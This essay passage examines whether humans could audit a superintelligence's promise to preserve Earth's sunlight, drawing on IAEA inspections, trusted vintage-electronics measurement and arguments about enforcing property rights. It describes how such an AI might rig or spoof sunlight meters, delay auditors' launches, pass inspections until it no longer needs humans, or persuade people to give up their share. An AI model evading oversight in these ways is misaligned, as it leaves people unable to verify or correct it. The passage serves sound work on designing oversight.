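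The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. When the council met, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Eleven members voted for it, so the meeting went ahead. Twice in 18 months, Iran's opponents also took military action after IAEA findings. But the attacks did not bring the inspectors back, and Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it.

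IAEA inspectors in Iran were backed by countries much stronger than Iran and still lost track of its uranium. A superintelligence with its own factories in space could expel inspectors without fearing bombs or sanctions. Humans could still measure its activities wherever they had access, but the IAEA's ways of getting access would not work.

### Who controls the instruments

Even inspectors with access need instruments that the other side has not rigged. When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, their hosts would not let them examine secret weapon parts and showed them only a green light on a radiation detector. Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) reports that one inspector said this proved only that the Americans had connected a green light to a battery. Alex Glaser, a Princeton engineer, explains that a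 country that owns the weapon, builds the detector and controls the room can always produce a green light.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, tried to solve this problem with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Their device compares an object's gamma rays with those of a trusted reference warhead and reports only whether they match. The computer's 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, so inspectors could check every one. The computer's designers could not have known it would be used to inspect warheads, which makes a hidden switch for that purpose very unlikely. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the device detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

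A light meter could be almost as simple. An old processor could do the single division it requires, and a person could write and check the whole program. Measuring waste heat or neutrinos takes far more complicated equipment and analysis. So if auditors can't rely on the AI, a floor on Earth's sunlight is much easier for them to check than a fraction of the Sun's output.

A superintelligence could not have tampered with the manufacture of meters built before it existed, which is also the main advantage of old chips. It might still tamper with the meters later or feed their sensors false signals. To produce a normal reading on a satellite with a square metre of sensors, it would need to shine only about 1.4 kilowatts of light on them, less than many electric kettles use. Auditors could make this harder by putting many meters in orbit and on the ground and keeping some of their locations secret.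 Clouds would hide a small dimming from meters on the ground, but a lasting 10 percent loss of sunlight would be noticeable in the output of solar panels all over the world.

Extra meters help less if they share a weakness. If each of three meters has an independent 10 percent chance of being rigged, the chance that all three are rigged is one in 1,000. If they come from one factory, and there is a 5 percent chance that the AI controls it, that chance rises to at least 5 percent. Auditors would want different designs, makers and operators, with at least one program that no AI had helped to write.

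Auditors would also need their own rockets, or spare meters already in orbit. An AI that ran the launch sites could leave a gap in the sunlight record by delaying a replacement meter. A swarm that doubles every eight months would grow to eight times its size during a two-year gap. The AI could blame the delay on an ordinary technical fault, and auditors might be unable to disprove this.

### Claims that nobody can enforce

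Even a perfect audit might change nothing. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that property rights always depend on someone's power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had the military power to take their gold. Lermen doubts that a chief executive who controlled a superintelligence would resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. The same argument applies to a written promise of sunlight. A superintelligence that wanted to stay within the law could also persuade people to sign away their share, and then an audit would find no breach.

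Other AIs might enforce the promise if they wanted agreements in general to hold. Lermen accepts that AIs might respect one another's property to avoid war, but sees no reason for them to extend this to humans. A reader of his essay answered with a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which animals compete for something worth V and the loser of a fight suffers harm C. If C is greater than V, animals that defend what they hold and leave alone what others hold do better than one that always fights. Such a rule could keep the peace between AIs of similar strength, but it would not protect humans from an AI that could take their sunlight while losing almost nothing.

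Humans would therefore need at least one powerful AI that saw a breach against them as a threat to itself. Roberts gives a discouraging precedent from nuclear treaties. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not endanger them. The AIs might also prefer to divide humanity's share among themselves. AIs that cared enough to enforce the promise could probably measure the sunlight themselves, so the human audit would matter mainly as a public record that no single AI controlled.

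In a discussion of Lermen's essay, one participant thought an audit in which several parties divide control of the sensors and evidence would work only if the parties had roughly equal power and could enforce the result. Otherwise the owner could ignore the auditors, or the auditors could gradually become a government. False accusations could also give someone an excuse to attack. Iran similarly accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes. Forethought's wardens would remove the need for equal power, but only if humans could trust them.

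Another possibility is to agree on consequences while humans still have power. For example, if inspectors found an undeclared factory, people could cut off the AI's electricity, stop its launches or withhold its next payment. This works only if the AI still needs something from humans and cannot disable the response. The trigger must also come early, because by the time a swarm dims the Sun by 0.1 percent, it catches about 19 billion times as much power as humanity uses. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm's useful power would pass humanity's present energy use about 11 years after the project began, when its collectors covered some 6,700 square kilometres and blocked less than a trillionth of the Sun's light.

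The trigger would therefore have to be an event such as an unauthorised launch or the first self-copying factory in space. Automatic consequences would prevent the hesitation that Iklé expected from governments, but a false alarm could then cause serious damage. An AI that planned to cheat could also pass every inspection until it no longer needed humans. In that case the arrangement would have delayed the breach, which would benefit humans only if they used the time to make themselves safer.

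Even if no one can punish the AI, people can still learn from an audit what is happening. They might then store food, build shelters or refuse to hand over whatever they still control. This depends on the AI leaving them free to act and on the meters detecting the breach. On the eight-month schedule, people would have about four years before the dimming reached 10 percent and another two before the swarm was nearly complete. They could hardly make enough preparations for everyone in that time, because growing the world's food under lamps would take about four times as much energy as humanity now uses.
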